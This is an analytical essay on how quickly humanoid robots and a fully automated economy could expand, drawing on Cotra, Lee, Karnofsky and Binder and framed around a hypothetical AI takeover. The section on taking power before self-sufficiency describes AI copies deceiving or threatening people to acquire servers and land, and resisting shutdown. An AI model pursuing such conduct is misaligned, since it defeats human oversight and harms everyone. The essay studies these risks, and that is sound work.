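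The hypothetical scenario in the first section required 100 million robots by the end of 2030. If humanoid production grew at a constant percentage rate from 200,000 a year at the end of 2027 to 10 million a year at the end of 2030, factories would have made only about 7.5 million by then. The next table extends the calculation, assuming that production doubles every year after 2030 and that no robot wears out.

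| Yearly production at the end of 2030 | Date of 10 million humanoids | Date of 100 million | Date of 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 million | Early 2033 | Mid-2036 | Late 2039 |
| 5 million | Late 2031 | Late 2034 | Early 2038 |
| 10 million | Early 2031 | Late 2033 | Early 2037 |
| 15 million | End of 2030 | Mid-2033 | Mid-2036 |

A tenfold difference in production at the end of 2030 changes the date of the 100-millionth robot by only about three years. The date when useful robots first appear is an assumption in the table, and it could easily matter more.

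### Cotra's definition of self-sufficient AI

Cotra (2026) proposes in *Self-sufficient AI* that AI systems count as self-sufficient if they and their machines could keep making more copies of the AI indefinitely after every human suddenly died.

Just to survive, the AI systems would need robots to constantly maintain the power supply and data centres, and eventually replace both. At first, the systems could add copies by making their software more efficient. Once those improvements ran out, they would have to mine quartz, make wafers and chips, and build data centres and power stations. To keep growing, they would also need to find new materials and energy sources as old ones ran short, and to prepare for threats such as solar storms.

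Cotra thinks AI might be able to do without people within five years, and more likely than not within ten, by early 2036. This depends on what people have automated as well as on what AI can do. If everyone died while people still ran all the power stations, even a very capable AI might not be able to build robots in time to save the grid. Cotra doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay automation within the AI industry by more than a couple of years once AI could do the work.

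In a later essay in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she divides automation into stages. AI reaches "adequacy" in an industry when machines alone can produce anything, however slowly. It reaches "parity" when removing the AI would reduce output more than removing the people, and "supremacy" when removing the people would increase output. Self-sufficiency requires only adequacy across the whole chain of AI production, from mines to data centres. Even then, losing the people could cause a severe drop in output.

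Cotra expects AI research to go through all three stages in roughly five years. The resulting AI systems would need far less data to learn new skills, including physical ones, and the main remaining task would be to build and deploy enough robots. About five of her ten years would then remain, though she expects physical automation to begin while the research is still under way. The production dates above would leave some of that time unused if self-sufficiency required 10 million humanoids, but only the faster rows would leave much if it required 100 million.

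### What Cotra and Lee disagree about

Lee gives self-sufficient AI less than a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, with a 10–20% chance that it never arrives. He expects it to take 10 to 20 years to go from a working prototype with all the relevant human abilities to "100 million or a billion" robots that are cheap and easy to repair.

He is less pessimistic about manufacturing than his median suggests. In the table, a billion robots arrive 9 to 12 years after the surge in demand, which overlaps with his range. This would take almost 20 years if production doubled only every two and a half years after 2030, starting from 3 million a year. Even then, manufacturing would leave 30 years of his median unexplained. Most of his disagreement with Cotra is therefore about when the prototype will exist and whether robots can replace the last human workers.

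Cotra believes today's humanoid robots mainly lack good enough AI. If so, better AI could quickly make the bodies already in production useful. Lee believes the bodies also fall short, because human hands combine many touch sensors with very precise movement, and a human body can work for decades while repairing itself. He compares humanoids to delivery robots from the company Starship, which seemed ready to spread everywhere when he saw them six years earlier. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still not everywhere.

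The number of robots in use depends heavily on how long each one lasts. Factories that made 10 million robots a year could keep 100 million at work if each lasted ten years, 10 million if each lasted one year, and only about 190,000 if each lasted a week. Shipment figures don't include robots' lifespans, so growth in production alone can't settle the argument.

Better robot hands are becoming available. *Shanghai's AgiBot Claims Over 43 Percent Global Market Share* (City News Service, 2026) reports that AgiLink, a spin-off of the Chinese robot maker AgiBot, has made more than 15,000 dexterous hands, and that its newest model has touch sensors over its whole surface. These are company claims, and they don't show how long such a hand lasts in a factory.

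Lee also expects specialised machines to do 95–99% of many jobs while people do the rest. A robot bolted to a factory floor is usually cheaper than a humanoid, as long as someone brings it parts. The tasks left to people are spread across the world, so a mine in Chile would still need someone in Chile. Cotra thinks a few thousand people and millions of robots might be enough to sustain a reasonably large AI population, but Lee considers thousands of people far too few.

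Lee and Cotra also disagree about unwritten knowledge. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears but their machines and textbooks remain, and suggests that the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production. Cotra replies that companies will have trained AI on this knowledge because automating the work is profitable, and that more intelligent systems could learn the rest by trial and error. If restarting production would take decades, as Lee suggests, trial and error would be too slow without people, because the existing chips would last only five to seven years.

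Cotra and Lee would both treat rapid growth in humanoid production as evidence for Cotra's view, and Lee says it would be a sign that he was wrong even if the robots weren't very good. Shipments roughly tripled in 2026, so he should probably move towards her position, but only slightly as long as most humanoids are used for performances, data collection or research.

### Taking power before self-sufficiency

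Even Lee accepts that AI could in theory run a society before robots could do everything, by having people wear cameras and earpieces and carry out its instructions. He thinks this might become possible a decade or more before full self-sufficiency, though he doubts that people would put up with it.

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argues that AI could defeat humanity without being more intelligent than people, provided there were enough copies. He assumes that training the first human-level system takes 10^30 operations and that running one copy takes 10^14 operations a second. The computing power used for training could then run one copy for 10^16 seconds (about 300 million years), or about 300 million copies for a year. That many copies would be equivalent to 5–10% of the world's working-age population.

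Running them all at once would take more hardware than this suggests. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second, so 300 million copies would need 30 million H100s running at full speed. Dean expects the leading AI company to have up to 20 million H100e at the end of 2027, enough for 200 million copies. Karnofsky also assumed that each copy needs a tenth as much computation as the central estimate in the report he used. At the central estimate, the company could run only 20 million copies, which would still be an enormous organisation.

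These AI systems would start without bodies or secure property. Karnofsky suggests that they could earn money, then persuade, deceive or threaten people into renting servers and buying land for them. People would officially own this "AI headquarters", as he calls it, so the authorities might not recognise the danger. The systems could expand it with factories, robots and weapons while other copies kept doing ordinary work for their owners. Companies might already have put AI in charge of many robots and military drones.

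Karnofsky thinks a large AI population would probably find a way to prevent people from shutting down its servers, for example by spreading across several sites or by making itself dangerous to attack. He compares the situation to a revolution, in which people wait until enough others are ready to act and then move quickly. He explains how AI systems might win a conflict, but says little about who would maintain the grid and make chips afterwards.

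AI systems would need people for some time, and Cotra considers it plausible that the systems could keep firm control in the meantime. If they needed 100 million humanoid robots to replace those people, the dates calculated above imply that the systems would remain dependent until at least 2033. Until then, strikes or sabotage at power stations and chip factories could seriously harm them.

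## How fast a fully automated economy could grow with today's technology

Robot factories need steel, machinery and electricity, so the number of robots can't keep doubling unless the industries that supply them grow too. Estimates of how fast all of these could grow usually assume full automation, meaning that machines can do every mental and physical task that production needs. The size of the human workforce then no longer limits output, and growth depends on how quickly factories, mines and power stations can together produce more factories, mines and power stations.

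### Rough estimates from wages and factory values

Even before full automation, AI could make human workers more productive. Davidson and Hadshar imagine manual workers carrying cameras and microphones, so that AI systems can watch their work, advise them as they go and coordinate large projects. They multiply three gains:

- Each worker produces about twice as much, because AI brings most people close to the level of the best workers.
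- Each company produces about three times as much, because AI brings average companies up to the level of the top ones.
- The manual workforce doubles, as office workers who have lost their jobs to AI switch to physical work.

The product is 12, which they round to about 10. That is probably too high. The gains for workers and companies overlap, since top companies owe part of their lead to better workers. The estimate also counts only labour, and ten times the output would need far more materials, machines and electricity. In any case, the gain happens only once, because people can't become more efficient forever.

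A population of robots that build robots could keep growing. Davidson and Hadshar estimate its initial doubling time in two ways, both assuming today's machinery and unlimited AI labour to control it.

One way to estimate how quickly factories could reproduce themselves is to divide their value by the value of what they make in a year. A $1 billion factory that makes $1 billion of new equipment a year can replace itself in a year. American manufacturers had $5.4 trillion of physical capital in 2022 and produced $2.6 trillion of value (Davidson and Hadshar misprint both figures as billions), which gives about 2.1 years. Davidson and Hadshar shorten this to a year or less, because automated factories could run day and night and AI managers might make them two to four times as productive.

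The other method is to estimate how soon a humanoid robot could pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times as many hours and was twice as productive per hour would do $240,000 worth of work a year. If it cost $100,000 to make, it would pay for itself in 100,000 / 240,000 = 0.42 years, or about five months.

Davidson and Hadshar think a doubling time of five months is too short, because today's robot prices include only a small yearly charge for the factory. If companies normally spread a factory's cost over ten years, they would need to recover it ten times as fast in an economy that doubled every year. Building factories in weeks would also be very expensive. These corrections raise the estimate to between one and two years, and removing the cost of human engineers and managers lowers it to about one year.

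Davidson and Hadshar trust the method based on factory values more, and rightly, because a robot can earn $240,000 a year only while labour is scarce, and wages would fall once there were hundreds of millions of robots. But that method has gaps too. Much of what manufacturers produce is food, medicine and other goods that can't be used to build factories, and the $5.4 trillion leaves out the mines and power stations that manufacturers rely on. Their conclusion is about a year in the main text but "a few years" at the end of the appendix.

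### What an input-output table records

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, fills these gaps in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) by tracking what every industry needs from every other. He uses an input-output table, a tool the economist Wassily Leontief developed in the 1930s. The table has a row for each kind of good and a column for each industry. For example, the entry in the aluminium row and the aircraft column shows how many cents' worth of aluminium go into each dollar's worth of aircraft.

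The American government surveys businesses every five years to compile these tables. The latest detailed version covers 2017, and Binder uses 398 of its industries. Companion tables record the buildings and equipment each industry owns and how quickly they wear out. Binder adds roads, water systems and public power stations, which raises the total capital stock from $27 trillion to $34 trillion.

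The method has a good record over short periods. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder 2026) reports that Leontief's 1945 projection of US steel demand in 1950 was accurate to within a couple of percentage points. An automated economy would be a much harder test, because the mix of industries would change far more than it did in those five years.

### From the table to a growth rate

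Everything an economy produces has to go somewhere. Industries use up some of it as materials, replace worn-out equipment with some, and install some as new equipment. People consume the rest or sell it abroad. For all industries at once, this gives the balance equation:

*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *λBx* + *c* + *e*

Here *x* lists the yearly output of each industry. The table *A* gives the materials needed per dollar of output, *D* the replacements for worn-out capital, and *B* the stock of buildings and equipment. Consumption is *c*, exports are *e*, and *λ* is the rate at which every industry grows.

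To find the fastest possible growth, Binder sets consumption and exports to zero and rearranges the equation:

(*I* − *A* − *D*)*x* = *λBx*

The left side is the output that remains after subtracting materials and replacements (*I* is the identity matrix, which leaves *x* unchanged). The right side is the new capital every industry needs to grow at the rate *λ*. A mathematical theorem guarantees that, for tables like these, one mix of industries balances the two sides at the highest sustainable rate. This is called the von Neumann growth rate, after the mathematician John von Neumann, who worked out how to calculate it.

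Suppose an economy has only two industries. Each machine in the machine industry makes one new machine a year from a tonne of steel, and each machine in the steel industry makes a tonne of steel a year. The economy grows fastest when half of its machines are in each industry. With 100 machines, 50 make steel and 50 use it to make 50 new machines a year, so *λ* is 50 / 100 = 0.5. If 80 machines were in the machine industry, the other 20 would make only enough steel for 20 new machines, and *λ* would fall to 0.2. If a tenth of all machines wore out each year, 10 of the 50 new machines would be replacements, and the best possible rate would be 0.4.

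Binder's growth rates compound continuously. A rate of *λ* multiplies output by *e*^*λ* each year, where *e* is now the constant 2.718, and output doubles every ln 2 / *λ* years. At a rate of 0.5, output grows by a factor of 1.65 each year and doubles in 1.4 years.

### Adding the costs of automation

With free labour and factories running as they do today, the American tables give a rate of 0.61 a year. Running plants around the clock, with realistic breaks for maintenance, raises it to 0.85. Binder then adds costs one at a time:

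| Costs included | Growth rate *λ* | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (free labour) | 0.85 | 2.3x | 10 months |
| Robots and computing power | 0.79 | 2.2x | 11 months |
| Higher mining and fuel costs | 0.70 | 2.0x | 12 months |
| Construction delays | 0.59 | 1.8x | 1.2 years |
| Consumption | 0.32 | 1.4x | 2.2 years |

The final doubling time would be 3 years instead of 2.2 if factories kept today's working hours, and 1.2 years if they never stopped.

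**Robots and computing power.** Binder assumes that a robot body costs $30,000 and does the work of about four people, because it works around the clock. A $425,000 share of a data centre, including one server with eight AI chips, replaces about 130 workers. Including these costs lowers the growth rate only from 0.85 to 0.79, because they are small compared with the cost of the factories.

The estimate of 130 workers is very uncertain because it depends on how much computing power is needed to match a human brain, and plausible figures for that span four orders of magnitude. By Binder's own calculation, a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would cut the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.46, lengthening the doubling time from 11 months to 18, although he claims in his later essay that such an increase would not significantly affect growth. The same calculation gives a rough idea of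 the effect if robots wore out much faster than he assumes.

Rapid growth would force miners to use poorer deposits. Copper ore was about 2% copper in 1900 and is about 0.5% today. If the economy reached ten times its current size, copper mines would need roughly three times as much equipment per tonne of copper. This would barely slow overall growth, because the economy depends far more on steel than on copper, and iron ore is plentiful.

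Oil is a bigger problem. Binder estimates that building a capital stock five times today's would take at least 2,500 billion barrels, but only about 1,500 billion remain. He models these difficulties by doubling the capital that mines and wells need, which lowers the growth rate to 0.70.

That adjustment looks too small for an economy that stops using fossil fuels. In his separate calculation for a fully electric economy, the rate before construction delays is 0.50 with nuclear power and 0.45 with solar power and four hours of battery storage, at projected 2030 costs. If delays reduced these rates by the same proportion as in the table, they would fall to about 0.4, a doubling time of 1.7 years. The solar rate would be lower if factories needed to run through the night, which takes about 14 hours of storage.

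Binder accounts for consumption with a standard economic formula in which the best growth rate is (*λ* − *ρ*) / *η*. The discount rate *ρ* measures how much people prefer consumption now to consumption later, and *η* measures how quickly extra consumption loses value to them. With *λ* = 0.59, *ρ* = 0.10 and *η* = 1.5, the formula gives 0.33, close to his result of 0.32.

Competition might push investment higher. If two equal countries could both grow at a rate of 0.8, and one reinvested everything while the other reinvested half, the first would have more than twice the output after two years. An AI system that had already taken control could ignore what people wanted to consume, so the rate of 0.59 may be more relevant to a takeover.

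The United States is typical of rich countries in this respect. Binder repeated the free-labour calculation with less detailed data for 18 rich countries, not including China. Excluding Ireland and Britain, whose figures he considers unreliable, the average rate was 0.54, the same as the American rate in that data. Germany had the lowest rate, 0.39, at which output would double in 1.8 years.

### How construction delays reduce growth

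A half-built factory uses up steel and machinery without producing anything. The delay costs little more than the interest on the money when the economy grows slowly, but if the economy doubles every year, waiting two years for a factory means missing two doublings.

*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* (Binder, 2026) explains the effect with a one-industry economy. If *κ* is the growth rate without any delay, and every new piece of capital takes *τ* years to start working, the actual rate satisfies *λ* = *κe*^(−*λτ*). Starting from 0.79, the equation gives these results:

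| Delay | Growth rate *λ* | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 0.9 years |
| 3 months | 0.67 | 1.0 years |
| 6 months | 0.59 | 1.2 years |
| 1 year | 0.49 | 1.4 years |
| 2 years | 0.37 | 1.9 years |
| 4 years | 0.27 | 2.6 years |

The full model with all its industries gives almost the same result for a six-month delay, 0.58. Factories finished earlier keep producing while builders work on new ones, which limits how much a long delay slows growth. But a long delay also reduces the benefit of other improvements. Factories that produced twice as much would double the growth rate if there were no delay, but would raise it by only 44% with a two-year delay.

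For his main result, Binder assumes an average delay of one month for equipment and six months for buildings. Builders use materials throughout construction, so he counts the average delay as half the construction time. A six-month delay therefore means the building takes a year to finish.

Most factories take one to two years to build today. Tesla's Shanghai factory took 168 days by Binder's count and ten months by MacAskill and Moorhouse's, perhaps because they measured different stages. Binder thinks robot crews working around the clock could finish most industrial buildings in three to six months. That seems possible for a car plant, but much less so for a chip factory, which now takes three to five years.

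### Why today's economy cannot start at this rate

The von Neumann rate applies only to an economy with the right mix of industries, and the current American economy mostly produces services and consumer goods. Machinery makes up 1.1% of its output, compared with 17.1% in Binder's fastest-growing mix. Construction would have to rise from 4.7% to 19.5%, and basic metals from 0.6% to 6.7%.

*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* (Binder, 2026) estimates how long this change would take. It begins with a simple case in which investors use a share *s* of the existing economy's yearly output, *Y*, to build a separate automated sector. That sector reinvests everything it makes, so its capital *K* grows by *λK* + *sY* a year. After *t* years, the capital is:

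*K* = (*sY*/*λ*)(*e*^(*λt*) − 1)

The automated sector matches the existing economy when its capital reaches *kY*, where *k* is the amount of capital needed per dollar of yearly output. Solving for the time gives:

*t* = ln(1 + *λk*/*s*) / *λ*

The United States invests about 13% of its output in buildings and equipment (*s*) and has about three dollars of capital for every dollar of yearly output (*k*). At a growth rate (*λ*) of 0.6 per year, *λk*/*s* is 0.6 × 3 / 0.13 = 13.8. Total output would therefore double in ln(1 + 13.8) / 0.6 = 4.5 years.

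| Share of output invested | Doubling time if *λ* = 0.3 | If *λ* = 0.6 | If *λ* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 22.7 years | 12.5 years | 6.8 years |
| 1% | 15.0 years | 8.7 years | 4.9 years |
| 13% | 6.9 years | 4.5 years | 2.8 years |

At a growth rate of 0.6, investing 130 times as much shortens the time until total output first doubles by less than a factor of three, because the automated sector soon gets more of its growth from its own output than from outside investment. This also makes later doublings faster. With 13% invested and the same growth rate, total output doubles again in another 1.75 years.

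Binder's full transition model divides the economy into 71 industries. A hypothetical planner decides what each one should produce and build, without letting anyone's consumption fall below today's level. Machinery and metal output can double within months, because both start small. Electricity and other utilities grow slowest, since power stations need a lot of capital and the economy already uses most of what they produce. Binder therefore treats utility output, a measure of energy supply, as the best single guide to the size of the economy.

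| Maximum share of output invested | Construction delay | First doubling of energy output | Second doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | None | 2.6 years | 1.9 years more |
| 50% | 6 months | 4.3 years | 2.3 years more |
| 50% | 1 year | 5.8 years | 2.6 years more |
| 30% | 6 months | 5.3 years | 3.2 years more |
| 30% | 1 year | 6.7 years | Over 3.3 years more |

Binder's preferred range for the first doubling is four to five years, and the second takes roughly half as long. His model has more than 20 million robots after about four years, so a shortage of robots doesn't slow growth. Converting existing buildings and machines would save at most a few months, because most of that stock is homes, shops and hospitals that people still use.

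If full automation arrived in January 2028, energy output would first double in 2032, after the hypothetical takeover scenario ends. Even an economy that started with the ideal mix of industries and grew at a rate of 0.59 per year would grow less than sixfold by the end of 2030.

A takeover requires only an automated sector large enough to sustain AI systems, not a doubling of the whole economy. In the simple case with a growth rate of 0.6, that sector would be 36% as large as the existing economy after three years if investors spent 13% of output on it, and about 3% as large if they spent 1%. Real construction delays would lower both figures. Still, an automated industrial base could become dangerous well before national output doubled.

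### Production methods that suit robots

The calculations so far assume that robots work exactly as people do now. Companies chose today's methods when workers were expensive and capital was cheap, but full automation would make labor cheap and capital expensive. In his third essay, Binder asks how much faster the economy could grow if each industry chose again from existing and past methods.

Removing everything that exists only for human workers is the most certain gain. Mines would not need to provide lunches, trucks would not need driver's cabs, and companies could close their offices and personnel departments. Assuming that AI also shortens construction time, the growth rate would be 0.88, even after accounting for delays.

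Better management would raise output a little. A factory at the 90th percentile of its industry produces about 50% more from the same inputs than an average one, and Binder assumes AI could close a third of that gap.

Equipment could also be cheaper and less durable. In an economy that doubled every year, output would grow about a billionfold during a machine's 30-year life, so the machine would contribute a negligible share of output for most of that time. Factories could use more labour and less machinery, since robots and computing power would replace a worker for about 8% of the current wage. Combining these changes gives a growth rate of 1.28 to 1.41 per year, or a doubling time of about six months.

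Older American input-output tables suggest a similar range. The rate at which the economy could grow if labour were free has more than halved since 1947, because manufacturers have replaced workers with expensive machines. A 1947 steel mill needed many more workers than a modern one but less equipment per tonne of steel, so it would be the better choice if labour were nearly free.

For each of up to 97 goods, Binder's model used the cheapest method from five years. Using only the goods he could compare in physical units, such as tonnes, and removing the costs of human workers, he got a rate of 1.12. Adding less comparable goods and the other changes raised it to between 1.69 and 1.84.

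His central range for the growth rate is 1 to 2 a year, which means the economy would double every four to eight months. The lower end is much better supported than the upper end, which relies on rough limits for how flimsy equipment can be and on price comparisons across 70 years. The range leaves out consumption and the rising cost of fuel and ore. Accounting for consumption with the formula above would lower a rate of 1.28 to about 0.79.

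### Chips and other specialised equipment

An input-output model assumes that the goods within each industry are interchangeable. The transition model has only 71 industries, so it groups EUV machines with ordinary industrial machinery. It might therefore show plenty of machinery even when chip factories would have to wait years for the EUV machines they need.

At the start, there might be enough chips. On Binder's central estimate, 0.23 × 10^15 operations a second, running constantly, could replace a person who works 2,000 hours a year. An H100 performs 1.98 × 10^15 operations a second, so it could replace eight or nine workers. The 100 million H100 equivalents that Dean forecasts for the end of 2027 could replace about 860 million workers, if nobody needed the chips for anything else. If replacing each worker took a hundred times as much computing power, the same chips could replace fewer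 than 9 million.

Keeping up with later growth would be harder. Binder's economy grows 1.8x a year with construction delays included. Dean's figures imply that production of computing power will grow about 1.7x a year after 2027, but part of that growth comes from better chips, and Binder assumes that technology does not improve. The area of chips produced would grow only about 1.25x a year, doubling about every three years.

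AI chips and data centres are a small part of the capital in Binder's model, so an automated economy could afford to spend far more on chip factories. It could also build extra factories early, because they take a long time to construct. This works over several doublings, but in the first few years suppliers can make only a limited number of EUV machines, however much the economy spends.

The same problem applies to gas turbines and large transformers. Binder's third essay leaves out the years that buyers spend waiting for these products, because the wait reflects a backlog of orders rather than the time it takes to build each item. That is reasonable for an economy that has already expanded its turbine factories. But a buyer in 2028 would still have to wait, so four to five years for the first doubling of energy output could easily be too short.

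### Economists' case for slow growth

Many economists expect AI to raise growth by much less. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey 2026) attributes most of the disagreement to production bottlenecks, which economists treat as a serious limit on growth.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, give a detailed version of this argument. They divide production into tasks that can't easily replace one another, and call the scarcest ones weak links. Their formula is a version of the one used earlier for research labour and computing power:

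*Y* = [Σ *Y*ᵢ^((*σ* − 1)/*σ*)]^(*σ*/(*σ* − 1))

Here *Y* is total output, *Y*ᵢ is the output of each task, and *σ* is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. As with research, a *σ* below 1 caps total output. If all tasks were equally important and *σ* were 0.5, having machines do half of the tasks at unlimited speed while people did the rest at today's pace would only double total output. Automating 90% of the tasks would raise it at most tenfold, and automating 99% at most a hundredfold.

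Jones and Tonetti fit their model to American data since 1950. They find that most productivity growth came from moving tasks from people to machines, which improve faster. If companies had automated no new tasks after 1950, 87% of the productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened. The result depends on what they call a "heroic measurement" of how many tasks companies automated each year, which they obtained by asking ChatGPT.

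If automation continues at its historical pace, the model predicts growth of only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry has, the model predicts that growth will keep accelerating until income becomes infinite around 2060. Infinite income is impossible in reality, but in the model it marks the point at which no weak links remain.

Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) reports that growth in this faster case reaches 13% a year by 2040. The blogger expects at least 30% by then because he thinks automation will happen sooner.

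| Forecast or calculation | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Jones and Tonetti, historical pace, 2075 | 2.5% | 28 years |
| Jones and Tonetti, computer-industry pace, 2040 | 13% | 5.7 years |
| Bayesian Investor, 2040 | At least 30% | 2.6 years or less |
| Binder, with consumption | 38% | 2.2 years |
| Binder, everything reinvested | 80% | 1.2 years |

The economists forecast national income, while Binder calculates physical output. Output can grow faster than income, because goods that machines make in huge quantities become cheap and count for less in national income. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) summarises the case that AI could advance rapidly and cause major changes while overall growth looked modest for perhaps two decades. The number of robots and power stations matters more for a takeover than their price,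 so low growth in national income would be only limited reassurance.

Binder and the economists agree more than they appear to in the table. In Jones and Tonetti's model, growth explodes once machines can do every task, and Binder's calculation assumes that they already can. Binder acknowledges that full automation may never happen, but argues that whether it does is a question about technology rather than economics.

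He also thinks the economy could grow quickly even if people still had to do a few tasks. If they had to do one task in 20, workers from the other 19 could move into it, so output could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. The arithmetic holds even if tasks can't substitute for each other at all. But it assumes that displaced workers can learn the remaining task, which might not be possible if it requires years of experience in a chip factory. Most humanoid robots still do little useful work, so the economists' account fits the present better.

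Weak links don't necessarily make AI safer. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) points out that they may delay the benefits while bringing some risks forward, because damaging a single link can do a lot of harm. For example, an AI system that could break into the financial system could do such harm before capable robots were available.

### Slow adoption and political limits

The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade. According to Jones and Tonetti, Aghion and Bunel questioned some of his assumptions and got 0.7 points. Binder objects that Acemoglu's estimate essentially holds AI's abilities at their 2023 level. The objection is fair, so Acemoglu's figure is of little use for predicting what would happen after full automation.

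More generally, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor regard AI as a normal technology and expect its adoption to take decades, as people and organisations adapt to it. Binder replies that hiring an AI worker would be more like hiring a skilled person than adopting cars or railways, and that people have adopted generative AI faster than they did personal computers or the internet. His evidence is stronger for software, where companies can add AI workers without constructing anything.

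He also calls a few years of slow adoption "a rounding error" compared with the uncertainty about when human-level AI will arrive. That may be true for a long-term growth forecast, but in a takeover scenario that lasts three years, a delay of the same length would give people much more time to respond.

Governments could also forbid rapid growth. Like MacAskill and Moorhouse, Binder expects competition between countries to undermine such bans. But a country that allowed automation would still need equipment from abroad. One company makes all the world's EUV machines, so a few governments could slow an industrial explosion in many countries by restricting exports.

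A reader who reposted Moorhouse's podcast *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026) on the Effective Altruism Forum objects that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood". The objection is correct, because the von Neumann rate is only the fastest that an economy could grow with a given set of production methods, whether or not investors and governments would choose that path. A forecast would also need estimates of when full automation will arrive, how much people will invest, and whether governments will allow such growth.

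## How much faster new technology could make it

With today's methods, a fully automated economy might double in about a year. Binder expects those methods to change long before minerals run short, because after a few doublings AI minds would vastly outnumber human ones and invent better technology. Some forecasters think doubling times could then fall to weeks, days or even hours. They base this on the physical limits of engineering, how fast living things multiply, how costs fall as production grows, and hypothetical machines that build things atom by atom.

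None of these doubling times applies until somebody has invented the technology. If a new kind of factory takes ten years to develop and then doubles every month, it adds nothing to growth for ten years and then expands a thousandfold in ten months.

### Energy payback time

Power stations take energy to build, which limits how fast the energy supply can grow. The energy payback time is how long an energy system takes to produce as much energy as was used to build it. For example, a solar panel that takes 100 megajoules (MJ) to make and produces 10 MJ a day has a payback time of ten days.

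If all the energy from a set of solar panels goes into making more panels, the set grows at a rate of at most 1/*T*, where *T* is the energy payback time. The shortest possible doubling time is *T* × ln 2, or about seven days for a payback time of ten days. Real growth would be slower because this calculation ignores every constraint except energy.

Binder calculates a similar payback time for each industry in the American input-output tables. It is the time the industry's equipment needs to produce enough to replace itself, including everything other industries buy from it along the way. These are his results for an economy that runs entirely on electricity from today's solar panels:

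| Industry | Payback time | Highest possible growth rate per year |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 1.6 years | 0.64 |
| Machine tools | 29 days | 12.6 |
| Iron and steel | 19 days | 19 |
| Computing | 10 days | 36 |

Electricity limits growth far more than anything else. Ignoring construction delays, the whole economy could grow at a rate of 0.48 a year, which would double it in 1.4 years.

Removing the energy limit would speed up growth less than you would expect from the table. In Binder's version with fossil fuels, removing it raises the growth rate only from 1.15 to about 1.5, because the industries that make machines and steel still have to supply one another.

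### Solar panels that last a year

Today's large solar farms take about a year to generate as much energy as was used to build them. Most of a panel's mass protects it outdoors for 25 years, which would be a waste in an economy that doubled every few months. Binder therefore designs panels, wires and batteries that last one year.

His main saving comes from using less material. The best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice the thermodynamic minimum energy per kilogram, and that ratio has barely changed in decades, so a much shorter payback time requires using fewer kilograms.

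The panel in his design is a plastic film weighing about 100 grams per square metre, similar to the sheets farmers spread over soil. Machines would unroll it and staple it to the ground. The film contains two layers of perovskite, a type of crystal that absorbs light so strongly that each layer can be half a thousandth of a millimetre thick.

Making a square metre of this film takes 4.08 MJ. A sunny site receives an average of 200 watts per square metre over day and night. The film converts 25% of that to electricity, and dust, heat and other losses reduce the output by a fifth, leaving 200 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 40 watts. Generating the energy needed to make the film alone therefore takes 4,080,000 / 40 = 102,000 seconds, or 1.2 days.

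Storing the power and carrying it to users takes much more energy than collecting it. The table divides the payback time of the full system among its parts, in days (rounded, so the columns may not add up exactly):

| Part | Used on site | Carried 1,000 km | Carried 3,000 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panels | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| Wires and converters | 0.8 | 6.6 | 23.8 |
| Batteries | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
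| Total | 4.3 | 10.4 | 28.4 |

Even if factories made every material with the thermodynamic minimum of energy, the 1,000 km system would still take 3.4 days to pay back.

Some of the components are not yet made at scale. Double-layer perovskite cells have reached 28% efficiency in the laboratory, but Binder needs about 25% from mass-produced film that lasts a year outdoors. His batteries, which store energy by turning iron ore into iron and letting it rust again, depend on a catalyst that researchers have tested for only hundreds of hours.

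Short equipment lifetimes would matter less in a fast-growing system, because most of the equipment would be new. At Binder's eventual growth rate of about 16 a year, 40% of the batteries would be more than 500 hours old, but only 3% more than 2,000 hours old. A catalyst that lasted three months would therefore be almost as good as one that lasted a year.

### Adding factories and delays

The payback time of 10.4 days leaves out the energy needed to build the factories that make the panels and wires. Binder estimates that construction energy for 36 industrial processes. For example, building an aluminium smelting cell takes 2.6 terajoules, and producing the aluminium it makes in a year takes 62 terajoules. Making aluminium in the cell therefore uses as much energy in about 16 days as building the cell did.

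A factory that runs for decades spreads its energy cost over a huge amount of output. When the economy grows at a rate *λ*, however, the average factory is only 1/*λ* old, so each product has to carry a larger share of the cost. Adding up all the processes for the 1,000 km system gives a payback time of 10.4 + 154*λ* days, with *λ* measured per day. The growth rate can't exceed 1 divided by the payback time, so the fastest rate satisfies:

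*λ*(10.4 + 154*λ*) = 1

The solution is *λ* = 0.054 per day, or about 20 per year. Binder then adds the time it takes to process materials and construct each factory:

| Costs included | Shortest doubling time |
|---|---|
| Energy to make panels, wires and batteries | 7 days |
| Energy to build the factories | 13 days |
| Processing and construction time | 16 days |

In the hypothetical takeover scenario, the number of robots had to double about every five weeks. An energy supply that doubled in 16 days could keep up. Even with factories as expensive as today's, the system could double in 32 days, not counting construction delays.

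Construction time is the most doubtful part of the estimate. Binder assumes that most factories take two to three weeks to build and start up, and those that run hottest up to five, whereas most factories now take one to two years. He used the AI model Claude to estimate construction times and design the factories. He checked the designs against today's industries and found that most needed between one and six times less energy to build, but he offers no similar check on the construction times.

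Binder's formula for delays in a one-industry economy gives a rough idea of how much this matters, starting from a rate of 20 a year:

| Delay before new equipment starts working | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| None | 13 days |
| 3 months | 7 weeks |
| 6 months | 10 weeks |
| 1 year | 4 months |
| 2 years | 6 months |

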